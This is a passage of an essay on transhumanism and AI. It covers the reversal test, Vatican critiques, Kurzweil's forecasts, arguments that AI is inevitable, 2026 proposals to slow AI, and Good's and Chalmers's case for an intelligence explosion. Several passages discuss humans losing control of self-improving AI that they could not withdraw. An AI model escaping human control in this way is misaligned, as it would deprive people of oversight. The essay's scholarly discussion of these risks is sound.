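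The reversal test is meant to detect this bias. Suppose that a safe and cheap drug would raise everyone's memory by a tenth, and that a critic thinks the results would be bad overall because people would brood on old injuries. The test is to ask the critic whether a drug that lowered everyone's memory by a tenth would do good. A critic who says yes is consistent. Most would say no, so they must believe that average memory is now at a local peak, where a change in either direction would make the overall consequences worse. A quantity that can vary continuously usually has few such peaks. It would be a coincidence if human memory had come to rest on one, so the critic needs to explain why it has.

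There might be a point beyond which more memory makes life worse. Forgetting is useful, and the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria described a man with an almost limitless memory who struggled to grasp the gist of what he read because the details crowded in. His case suggests that such a point exists, but not that it lies at today's average. People's memories already differ, and those with somewhat better ones do not seem to be worse off. The usefulness of forgetting is therefore a weak argument against increasing memory by a tenth, though it could be a strong one against increasing it tenfold.

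Bostrom and Ord discuss several other ways to meet the challenge. The change might be too disruptive, for instance because schools would have to rewrite their courses, but the disruption is temporary and the benefits last. The change might also be risky, but the unexpected results could be good as well as bad, and cleverer people might be better at preventing disasters. A greatly altered person might no longer be the same person, though this hardly applies to a small improvement.

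Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to weigh all these considerations together. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and threatens to damage everyone's memory slightly. Most people would surely want a gene therapy that permanently improved memory by just enough to make up the loss. Years after they receive it, the poison begins to disappear, so their memory will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to stop this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if the higher level is acceptable then, there is a strong initial case for bringing it about now, when there is no poison. The thought experiment is effective, but people might refuse to poison the water because they think it wrong to damage anyone's brain, not because they have judged the consequences of better memory. Bostrom and Ord admit that the two situations may differ in ways unrelated to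 consequences.

The test challenges one of Kass's positions. He chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, whose 2003 report *Beyond Therapy* suggested that very long lives might lose some of their worth. Bostrom and Ord point out that the council wondered whether longevity had already gone too far, said it would not favour shortening the average lifespan even if it could, and then dropped the subject. The council denied that the present lifespan was ideal but did not explain why both a longer and a shorter one would be worse. The test does not apply to Kass's repugnance at cloning, because cloning is not a quantity that could be increased or decreased.

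Sandel may pass the reversal test, since Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, and so isn't defending the status quo. They also concede that their method cannot fully deal with objections such as Habermas's, which concern who may decide for whom. Nor can the test answer Rubin's charge, because using it requires judging whether the results would be good overall, and he doubts that people have a standard for judging this once the results are no longer human.

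Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test is also less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. This is an important limit for transhumanists, who want posthumans and not just people with slightly better memories. A long series of small steps might lead there, but the test would have to be applied again at each step, and its result would change once memory had passed its best level. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that critics can meet its burden of proof in a way its inventors overlooked, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

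### Why evolution did not do it already

Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed another test for enhancements. They ask why evolution has not already made a change if it would be so good. Evolution shaped the human body through a very long process of trial and error, and someone who wants to alter the body should be able to explain why that process did not produce the improvement.

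Bostrom and Ord had already described several reasons why evolution might not have given us a trait that would benefit us now. Circumstances may have changed, as they have for the human taste for sugar, which was an advantage when food was scarce but is a danger in a rich country. An improvement may once have had drawbacks that matter less today. A larger brain needs more energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. The trait may never have arisen, especially if it needed several mutations at once and the intermediate stages were harmful. Evolution also selects for reproduction rather than for living well, so a talent for cheating might leave more descendants without making anyone's life better.

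The test cautiously supports using drugs to improve memory. If the main drawback of better memory was that it required more food, that drawback matters much less now, and numeracy and literacy are more useful than they were on the savannah. But if a drug worked by suppressing some other function, such as the ability to discard what is irrelevant, the fact that evolution didn't improve memory further would be a reason for caution. The result therefore depends on how a particular drug works and what it might disturb.

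It gives little guidance about machines. Chess programs and theorem provers did not evolve by natural selection, so a machine's lack of an ability is no sign that the ability would be harmful. Developers do train AI systems by a kind of trial and error, but they choose what counts as success. Their failure to find an improvement might show that their target or method was poor, but not that the improvement would have hidden harms for people.

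### What the Vatican documents add

Two Vatican documents of 2026 make a religious case against transhumanism, and neither simply tells people to stay within their limits. The International Theological Commission, a body of Catholic theologians, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* in March. The commission distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism, which it defines as a movement that denies there is any human form worth preserving. It regards the desire to surpass oneself as part of human nature and objects only when this comes to mean replacing or suppressing the human. Its model is Dante, who uses the verb *transumanar* in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human through union with God rather than through technique.

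The commission accuses transhumanists of resenting the human condition, especially the body, and of accepting people only if they become more perfect. It also says that transhumanists risk dividing humanity into an enhanced class and a primitive remainder, and that they treat religion as an obstacle to research. Like Sandel, it focuses on the child, whose life is "given, not produced", and it would rather see people who want to enhance humanity help families welcome children. It describes dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life, and says that a disability can be an occasion for wisdom and beauty, although God does not directly will it. On how far enhancement may go, it asks for a balance between "what is technically possible and what is humanly sensible", which does not help much in deciding about a memory drug.

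Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed on 25 May and discusses transhumanism in its third chapter. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist's response, quotes Leo as calling transhumanism and posthumanism an "archipelago of conceptual islands". Leo mainly fears that some people will justify "necessary sacrifices" in the name of progress, and that the most vulnerable will bear them for the sake of improving the species. Yet he too writes that human beings "are not confined by the boundaries of their own nature". He says they transcend themselves through love and should neither flee reality nor despise their limitations.

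The response agrees with much of this, including the concern for the vulnerable, but objects that the Pope's humanism dates from the Renaissance and may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age. It argues that Christian transhumanists can take what is sound from both humanism and secular transhumanism, and use technology in "truly becoming more than human" through faith, hope and love. A reader asked whether "more fully human" would be better, since "more than human" might imply that God's creation of humans was not enough. Catholic teaching has used both phrases: *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* quotes Pope Francis as saying that people become fully human when they become more than human. The disagreement is about whether technology can play any part in this or whether it is God's work alone.

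Some of these claims depend on Christian belief. The commission holds that an immortal soul gives the body its form, and that God calls every person to a share in divine life. If so, no machine or drug can provide what people most need, but someone who does not share these beliefs has no reason to accept that conclusion. The warnings about a divided humanity and about sacrificing the weak require only the belief that every person matters, so Hughes, an atheist and a transhumanist, could accept them.

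If life is a gift from God, people may owe something for it. Sandel thought that the idea of life as a gift could do without God, since we speak of a musician's gift without asking where it came from. But "gift" then means only something that nobody earned, and people rightly change many unearned things, including inherited diseases. Without a giver, all that remains of the idea is that a child should not have to meet a specification to be loved by their parents. An unbeliever can accept this and still think that loving parents might use a safe enhancement.

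### Ability outside a human life

Kass, Sandel and Habermas offer little reason to object to a machine that proves a theorem, because it doesn't alter anyone's body or design anyone's child. Rubin's complaint applies to AI more easily, because AI developers separate an ability such as reasoning from the human life in which people learned to value it.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a similar complaint about the word "superhuman". *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) argues that it means human, but more so. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, but more intensely, while a cheetah doesn't qualify just because it can outrun us. At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of losing control to superhuman AI, how a system without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence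 could be called superhuman just for solving problems faster. She thinks this usage is harmful because calling a machine superhuman for completing tasks well implies that humans are machines that complete them badly. She adds that employers have encouraged workers to see themselves this way since the start of the industrial age.

Since she wrote, AI systems have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades and contributed new results in science. Her description of ChatGPT as a mindless "regurgitator" of culture no longer fits the best of them, because they can find proofs that nobody had found before. But her main argument does not require machines to be incompetent, since a system could prove every theorem on a mathematician's list and still have no friends and nothing to hope for. Nautilus also quotes her as saying that brains and machine-learning models resemble each other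 only superficially. Whether that rules out experience in a machine is a separate dispute.

Vallor's point about the word "superhuman" has limits too. People who call a chess program superhuman mean only that it plays better than anyone alive. Bengio's warnings don't depend on the word either, since a machine like Bostrom's paperclip maker would be dangerous whatever people called it. Vallor agrees that governments urgently need to control powerful and unreliable systems more effectively.

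Her examples are more useful than her definition for judging AI enthusiasm. She would like AI to take over tax forms, environmental clean-up and the analysis of climate and supply chains, but would keep it from replacing writers and artists. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who noticed that people came to value cooking more after the microwave oven made it unnecessary. Some activities matter only for their results, as when a patient does not care whether a person or a machine discovered the cure, while in others much of the good lies in doing them. Mathematics can be valued in both ways. An engineer can use a theorem no matter who proved it, but a mathematician who wanted to understand why it is true may gain little from a proof that nobody can follow. AI's achievements support the enhancement assumption where results are what matter, but leave it in doubt for activities that people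 value for their own sake.

### Whether intelligence helps a species last

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), Klotz questions whether general intelligence is valuable at all in the long run. The paper measures success by how long a kind of organism persists, because this standard does not favour clever species in advance. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for over 450 million and cyanobacteria for roughly three billion. Large brains also need a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its resting energy. Klotz cites research that found lower death rates in bird species with relatively larger brains, and other research that found a greater risk of extinction in larger-brained mammals, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. When an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs 66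 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many things and could burrow or live in water.

Klotz's central argument is an "existential risk paradox", in which general intelligence is the only biological strategy that produces threats to the survival of the species that has it. People needed some 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks the danger is inherent in intelligence, because a species that can remake its surroundings can also wreck them. If so, even an AI whose goals matched ours would pose the same danger.

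The comparison with other organisms is weak because humans are one species, while horseshoe crabs are a family and cyanobacteria a phylum. A fairer comparison would be with mammals, which have lasted for around 200 million years. The mass extinctions also don't show whether general intelligence helps a species survive, because no species had it then. Klotz concedes that an advanced intelligence might fare better against an asteroid, but calls this speculative. It became a little less speculative in 2022, when NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

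Persistence is also an odd measure of what people want from intelligence. Nobody would choose to be a horseshoe crab just because the species has survived so long. Klotz grants that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be worth having however long a species lasts, and he describes his evidence as suggestive rather than conclusive. Because his argument is about persistence, AI's successes in mathematics and science do not refute it. They show that intelligence is powerful in the short run, which he never denied, but they are not evidence about the next million years.

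The remaining claim, that intelligence creates dangers faster than it creates protection, rests on evidence from one species and mostly from one century. In that century people built nuclear arsenals but also eradicated smallpox. Klotz concludes that those who want to build AI with general intelligence should have to show that the risks are manageable. Bostrom and Ord instead place the burden of proof on those who think the present level of intelligence is best. The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because Bostrom and Ord assume an enhancement that is already medically safe and accept that caution is right when the likely losses outweigh the likely gains. A person can stop taking a memory drug that turns out badly, but people might be unable to withdraw an AI that had become more capable than them.

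## Whether technological progress is inevitable and good

Klotz's demand that AI developers first show they can manage the risks makes sense only if developers who can't show this could hold back. Many transhumanists have doubted that anyone could, because they expect technology to advance whatever people decide. This attitude mixes three claims: that technology will keep advancing, that nobody can stop it, and that its advance makes life better.

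A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Computers might keep getting faster for fifty years because nobody tries to stop it, even though a determined government could. An arms race might be impossible to stop and still leave everyone worse off. The claims also need different evidence. A past trend gives some support to a forecast. But to learn whether people can stop a technology, we have to look at what happened when they tried, and to learn whether it helped them, we need facts about their health and happiness.

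### From Condorcet to Kurzweil

Condorcet accepted all three claims. In a passage that Hughes quotes, he wrote that progress might vary in speed but would never reverse, and that it was now "independent of any power that might wish to halt it". He wrote this while hiding from the French revolutionary government, and he died before the book appeared. He allowed for exceptions, such as a catastrophe that deprived humanity of its faculties or resources, though no one in the 1790s could have caused one.

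Others thought nature guaranteed progress. Kant saw history as carrying out nature's hidden plan, and Darwin expected natural selection to move bodies and minds towards perfection. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's defender and Julian Huxley's grandfather, argued in 1888 that evolution adapts creatures to their conditions, which determine whether the change is upward or downward. Hughes agrees. Natural selection has ended far more species than it has improved, and it doesn't guarantee that ours will survive or improve.

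The American historian Henry Adams tried to quantify the belief. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he started in 1904 with the rate at which coal output doubled, derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it, and later applied this law to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published the first claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. He thought nobody could yet predict which technical processes would produce it, and that this did not matter.

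### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, gives the fullest argument for expecting progress to accelerate.

1. In any evolutionary process, including technology, people or organisms use the results of one stage to produce the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, for example.
2. The rate of progress therefore grows exponentially, which means that it multiplies by a constant factor in each period instead of rising by a constant amount.
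3. As a technology becomes more useful, people invest more in it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.
4. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits. Another then replaces it, and growth continues.

Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. At that pace, a century would contain about 14,800 years of progress at its starting rate. He estimated 20,000 years for the twenty-first century because he also expected the doubling time to shrink.

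Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars would buy in 49 machines, from the electromechanical calculators of the early twentieth century to the personal computers of his own day. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Meanwhile, engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, described only the latest of these methods. Kurzweil expected the law to stop holding by 2019 and another method to take over.

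Kurzweil also applies his law of accelerating returns to the whole history of life, where his evidence is much weaker. One of his charts plots milestones from the first cells to modern inventions, and the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter, objects that he chose the milestones with hindsight. The biological ones mostly lead to humans, as if evolution had been aiming at us, and the technological ones leave out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway. People also remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose someone lists events from 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago. The gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years, which looks like acceleration, but a person who chose events in the same way in 1800 would have seen the same acceleration towards 1800.

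Kurzweil answers that he found the same pattern in milestones from fifteen other sources. That rules out a purely personal bias, but the people who compiled those lists would have looked back from about the same point in time as he did. The objection shows that this kind of chart can't measure acceleration, even if it occurred. A series such as computing speed per dollar can measure it.

The shape of the curve is also in dispute. Many things grow along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all as they approach a ceiling. In the simplest version, something of size x with a ceiling K grows at the proportional rate r(1 − x/K). At a tenth of its ceiling, it is still growing at nine-tenths of its original rate r, so it is easy to mistake the early part of the curve for an exponential. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but thinks successive ones add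 up to an exponential because each is steeper than the last. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, believes the total is itself the middle of a larger S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when it will level off.

Modis's own method has failed too. According to Fisher and Severini, in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent. Neither man can tell from the curve where growth will stop. A series of S-curves produces exponential growth only if each new method arrives in time and goes far enough beyond the last, and past successes don't guarantee the next.

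Sustaining Moore's law has taken ever more research. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a study by a team of economists, who found that between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold, while the research effort needed to sustain the doubling rose eighteen-fold. The chapter also cites the engineer Tsu-Jae King Liu, a member of Intel's board, who said that the cost per transistor has risen in recent generations. It concludes that Moore's law is an example of diminishing returns. That is right about the return on each researcher, but Kurzweil had said that people would put more resources into a technology as it improved. Diminishing returns therefore threaten his law only if the extra resources run out. Because the number of human researchers is limited, whether the law holds depends largely on whether machines can do their work, which is also the question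 behind the intelligence explosion.

Even a trend with a long record is not a law of nature. We could use a law to work out what must happen if conditions changed, for instance if governments taxed chips heavily or a war destroyed the factories. Kurzweil points out that the growth of computing continued through wars and depressions, which is evidence that it is robust. But he also quotes an IBM scientist, Randy Isaac, who suspected that Moore's law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". If Isaac was right, the trend held because companies worked to keep up with it, and they could have stopped. Bostrom is more cautious than Kurzweil. He says that a posthuman future requires current trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible, and he considers both likely but thinks no one can guarantee either.

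### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for others to check. He told Fortune (2017) that in the late 1990s he had made 147 predictions about 2009, and that 86 per cent were correct, 78 per cent of them to the exact year. He admitted that he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by then. The figures come from his own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives an earlier count of his, covering 108 predictions from the same 1999 book, of which he rated 89 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct.

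Independent assessors were much less generous. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through another website, put those figures at 30 and 57 per cent. Volunteers who later assessed Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 found about half plainly false.

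Part of the gap comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance travellers would use intelligent roads and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first statement false and the second true, which gave him half marks even though the predicted change had not happened. Several predictions may also depend on a single trend in chip prices, so one good guess can count as many correct predictions. Armstrong still considers Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, since specific predictions made ten years ahead would rarely come true by luck, but he considers him a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

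His most important forecast, which *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, is that machines will "do everything that any human being can do" before the end of 2029. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Fisher and Severini quote, observed that the vast majority of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of such optimism. In late 2026, the forecast looks like a serious estimate. AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* But taken literally, "everything" includes nursing a patient and rewiring an old house, and success in mathematics does not settle whether machines will do those by 2029.

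Even if the date proves right, it will not confirm the general law, because one field can progress very fast without all technology accelerating together. Kurzweil has also applied the law to medicine, with worse results. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports his 2009 prediction that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. No technology could do this by 2024. A commenter on Armstrong's assessment also noticed that Kurzweil's predictions were better about software than about hardware or biology.

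### Verdoux's case against progress

Even if Kurzweil is right about how fast technology will advance, life could still get worse. Verdoux (2009) made this case from inside the movement in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*. Verdoux was a pen name of Émile (formerly Phil) Torres, who later became a prominent critic of transhumanism.

Verdoux first considers technology's growing destructive power. Before 1945 the only notable threat to the whole species was an asteroid or comet, and one a kilometre across hits the Earth perhaps once in half a million years. In 2002 Bostrom listed 23 kinds of existential risk that had appeared or might soon appear, nearly all of them created by technology. Verdoux also cites estimates of the danger, including the philosopher John Leslie's 30 per cent chance of extinction within five centuries. If the most dangerous technologies grow exponentially, as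 transhumanists say, the dangers may too, until they produce an "existential risk singularity".

This argument turns Kurzweil's law against his optimism, but several of its steps are weak. A longer list of risks does not imply a higher probability of catastrophe, since one likely disaster matters more than twenty remote ones. The estimates are personal judgements about different periods, so they cannot establish a trend. Defences may also improve, as the author conceded in *Rational Capitulationism* (Torres, 2009), a summary published under the name Torres. The argument is still important because technological progress has made people able to cause the kind of catastrophe that Condorcet treated as a remote exception.

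Verdoux also complains that believers in progress count the problems technology solves and forget the ones it caused. Kurzweil had suggested that tiny police robots could protect the world from runaway self-replicating machines, an imagined disaster known as grey goo. Verdoux replies that if the robots worked, people would be about as safe as they were before anyone built such machines, "except with more anxieties". Petrol cars once seemed a clean alternative to horses, whose manure filled city streets. Many of today's cases of heart disease and diabetes result from modern ways of living. These are fair corrections, and any assessment of progress should count both the problems solved and the problems caused, but they do not show that technology has done more harm than good. Hunter-gatherers lost a large share of their children to infections and injuries that modern technology did not cause.

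The last argument concerns well-being. Kurzweil often compares the present with the short, disease-ridden lives of a few centuries ago. Verdoux answers by citing the anthropologist Mark Cohen, who argued in 1989 that European city-dwellers of the fourteenth to eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed and sickest people who ever lived. On Cohen's evidence, health declined after hunter-gatherers took up farming, and for most people it did not clearly recover until the twentieth century, when the gains went mainly to the better-off in rich countries.

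The decline under farming is strong evidence against steady progress, because it means that better tools did not reliably bring better lives for some ten thousand years. It is weaker evidence against progress now, since the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, whom Verdoux cites for the decline, also thought that the move to industrial society had improved life. So technology can make most people worse off for a very long time and then make them better off, and we cannot tell from either period what AI will do.

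### Why Verdoux stayed

Despite all this, Verdoux remained a transhumanist because he thought every alternative was more dangerous. Governments could ban whole fields such as genetic engineering, but the knowledge and basic equipment had already spread, so a ban would push the work into hidden laboratories. They could forbid engineers to alter people while letting them alter the world, as the political theorist Francis Fukuyama wished, but this would leave the most dangerous inventions in place. Humanity could return to hunting and gathering, but most people now alive would starve. Enhanced people, however, might be clever enough to handle the risks. Verdoux called this position "rational capitulationism".

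Verdoux's position shows that someone can want posthumans without believing in progress. But it replaces the belief that technology is good with the belief that nobody can stop it, which has thin support. Verdoux mostly considers total bans, and says little about delaying a technology or limiting who may use it. Such restrictions have sometimes worked. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Other attempts have failed, as when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

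Whether the argument holds also depends on the technology. Verdoux's hidden laboratories need only knowledge and cheap equipment. Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works), they are easy to copy. It is therefore more practical to control AI models before they are trained than after they are released.

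### How transhumanists changed their minds

Other transhumanists shared Verdoux's doubts about progress. Hughes reports that transhumanists became less confident after technology shares crashed in 2000, and that more of them began to study disasters. In a 2009 paper, Bostrom warned that it is "far from a conceptual truth" that greater technological capability makes things go better. He argued that even if the two had gone together in the past, people should not assume that they always would. He suggested speaking of technological "development" instead of "progress", though Verdoux noted that he still used "progress" later in the same paper.

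The movement's official statement changed too. The 1998 Transhumanist Declaration said it would be tragic if people lost the benefits of new technology through "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", or if technology wiped out intelligent life. In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board of Humanity+ adopted a new version. It described realistic ways people could lose most or all of what they value, made reducing existential risk an urgent priority, and added that "although all progress is change, not all change is progress." Both versions mentioned extinction, but the 2009 version no longer paired it with a complaint about prohibitions.

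A post in The New Atlantis welcomed Hughes's caution but objected that he had not explained why fatalism was so common among transhumanists. It argued that transhumanists define progress as the removal of limits and have no account of what people should do once the limits are gone. Without a final goal, the post argued, their pursuit of more power never ends and becomes its own purpose. The post found the new Declaration no better, since any society might say that it wants to reduce risks and make responsible decisions.

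This explains why someone might never want to stop, but it is less good at explaining why they would think that nobody can, because plenty of people want things they know they may not get. It is also a little unfair to the Declaration, which names some goods, including health, relief from grave suffering, and greater foresight and wisdom. These are ordinary goods, but people can use them to judge whether a particular change has been an improvement. Hughes offers another explanation for the fatalism, comparing it with religious expectations of the end of the world.

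### Who says that AI is inevitable

In the debate over AI, critics have looked to money and power to explain fatalism. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan (2025) writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, they mean "you can't stop us". O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which technology executives predict human-level AI in five to twenty years, soon enough to justify huge investments now but too far away for anyone to hold them to it. Investors then fund this work, researchers follow the money, and governments delay regulation for fear of harming their own companies. Other uses of AI receive less, so the future comes to resemble the forecast.

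O'Sullivan adds that the promised date has kept slipping since the middle of the twentieth century. That complaint was reasonable for decades, but the advances of 2026 have made it much weaker. His main point does not depend on it. A forecast can come true because people acted on it, so its success does not show that they had no choice. But a belief can be useful to powerful people and still be correct, so finding out who benefits does not show whether anyone could stop.

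Fisher and Severini reach a similar conclusion with less suspicion of motives. They argue that predictions of a transformed society rest on views about history that no technical result can settle, such as whether old trends will continue. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2021 described the future as "unstoppable". Vinge noticed in 1993 that people who believe this have a strong reason to get there first. If human-level AI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Later results have weakened some of their doubts about the technology. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that systems that learn from human behaviour will not do better than humans, but AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had managed to prove. These successes do not undermine the argument about competition,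 which concerns what people choose to build.

Competition can make a choice very hard to reverse. Suppose two companies would both rather go slowly together than race. If each would keep to the slow pace as long as it trusted the other to do the same, only fear keeps them racing, and reliable inspections might be enough to end the race. But if either would rush ahead while the other waited, trust is not enough, and somebody has to enforce an agreement. Rival states face the same problem with no government above them to enforce one. Fisher and Severini's argument works best where fear is the main cause of the race. AI now brings in money and matters to national security, so companies and states have reasons to compete even if they have no theory about where history is going.

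### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In 2026 some of the people best placed to speed up AI development asked for it to slow down. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

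At the end of that month, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. Such an agreement needs a measure that rivals can check and trust, and they do not yet have one.

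AI leaders' requests for a slowdown are evidence against the idea that everyone in the industry wants to go as fast as possible. They are also consistent with companies being willing to slow down if others did, but they do not show that a slowdown is possible. A company can ask for a slowdown without slowing down itself, and some people doubt the motives behind the requests. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

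The actions of companies and governments are better evidence, and so far they point the other way. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, the same month their leaders were proposing limits. Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Trump said in November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December, that the best freely downloadable model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Amodei's waiting period could use up most of that lead unless Chinese developers also waited.

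This suggests that no company can easily slow down alone, though the evidence covers only a few months. Showing that slowing down is possible would take a larger concession, such as a company giving up a profitable training run because its rivals had agreed to do the same, or two governments letting each other's inspectors into their data centres. Even that would not show whether people can stop AI altogether, which most of these proposals do not attempt. Amodei opposes a general pause and wants time for testing between models. Altman and Brockman go further in one respect, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

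## Whether machine intelligence would improve itself explosively

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would come when a much stronger model is ready to help build its successor. That moment matters because of a roughly sixty-year-old argument. Engineers have always used tools to make better tools, but people did the designing. If machines do the designing too, each generation might produce a better one sooner than the last. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people would then face large decisions far faster than their institutions can handle, with no time for slow trial and error.

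Better machines are better at finding improvements, but improvements usually get harder to find. Whether self-improvement becomes explosive depends on which effect is stronger and for how long.

### Machines that design machines

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. His better-known version of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

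1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

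The third step is hard to deny if the machine exists. The fourth needs more support than Good gave it. Suppose the machine takes ten years to improve its design by 1 per cent, and its successor takes another ten to improve it by half a per cent. Each machine has designed a better one, but there has been no intelligence explosion. Good also assumed that "better" means the same thing at every stage, so that the machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that the scale has no upper limit nearby.

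In his 1965 article, I. J. Good wrongly predicted that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This error counts against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't test whether such a machine would improve itself explosively, because no machine of that century could do the work of an AI researcher.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

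1. There will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on. He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so faster. He supports the second by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can improve to get more intelligent systems, such as programming or machine learning. Sexual reproduction is not such a method, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at it.

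The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on, the gains compound without end. He admits that the thesis may fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, in which case endless improvements would raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent in total.

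Chalmers also acknowledges that his argument assumes intelligence is a single quantity. If the argument works on one scale, he writes, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a second version that does not depend on a measure of intelligence. It needs only a self-improving capacity, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises with it. This improves on Good's argument because it replaces a vague assumption with one that people can test. Someone has to show, for example, that better programming brings better science, a connection Chalmers finds more plausible than one between programming and happiness. But the second version still assumes that the self-improving capacity keeps improving itself for many rounds.

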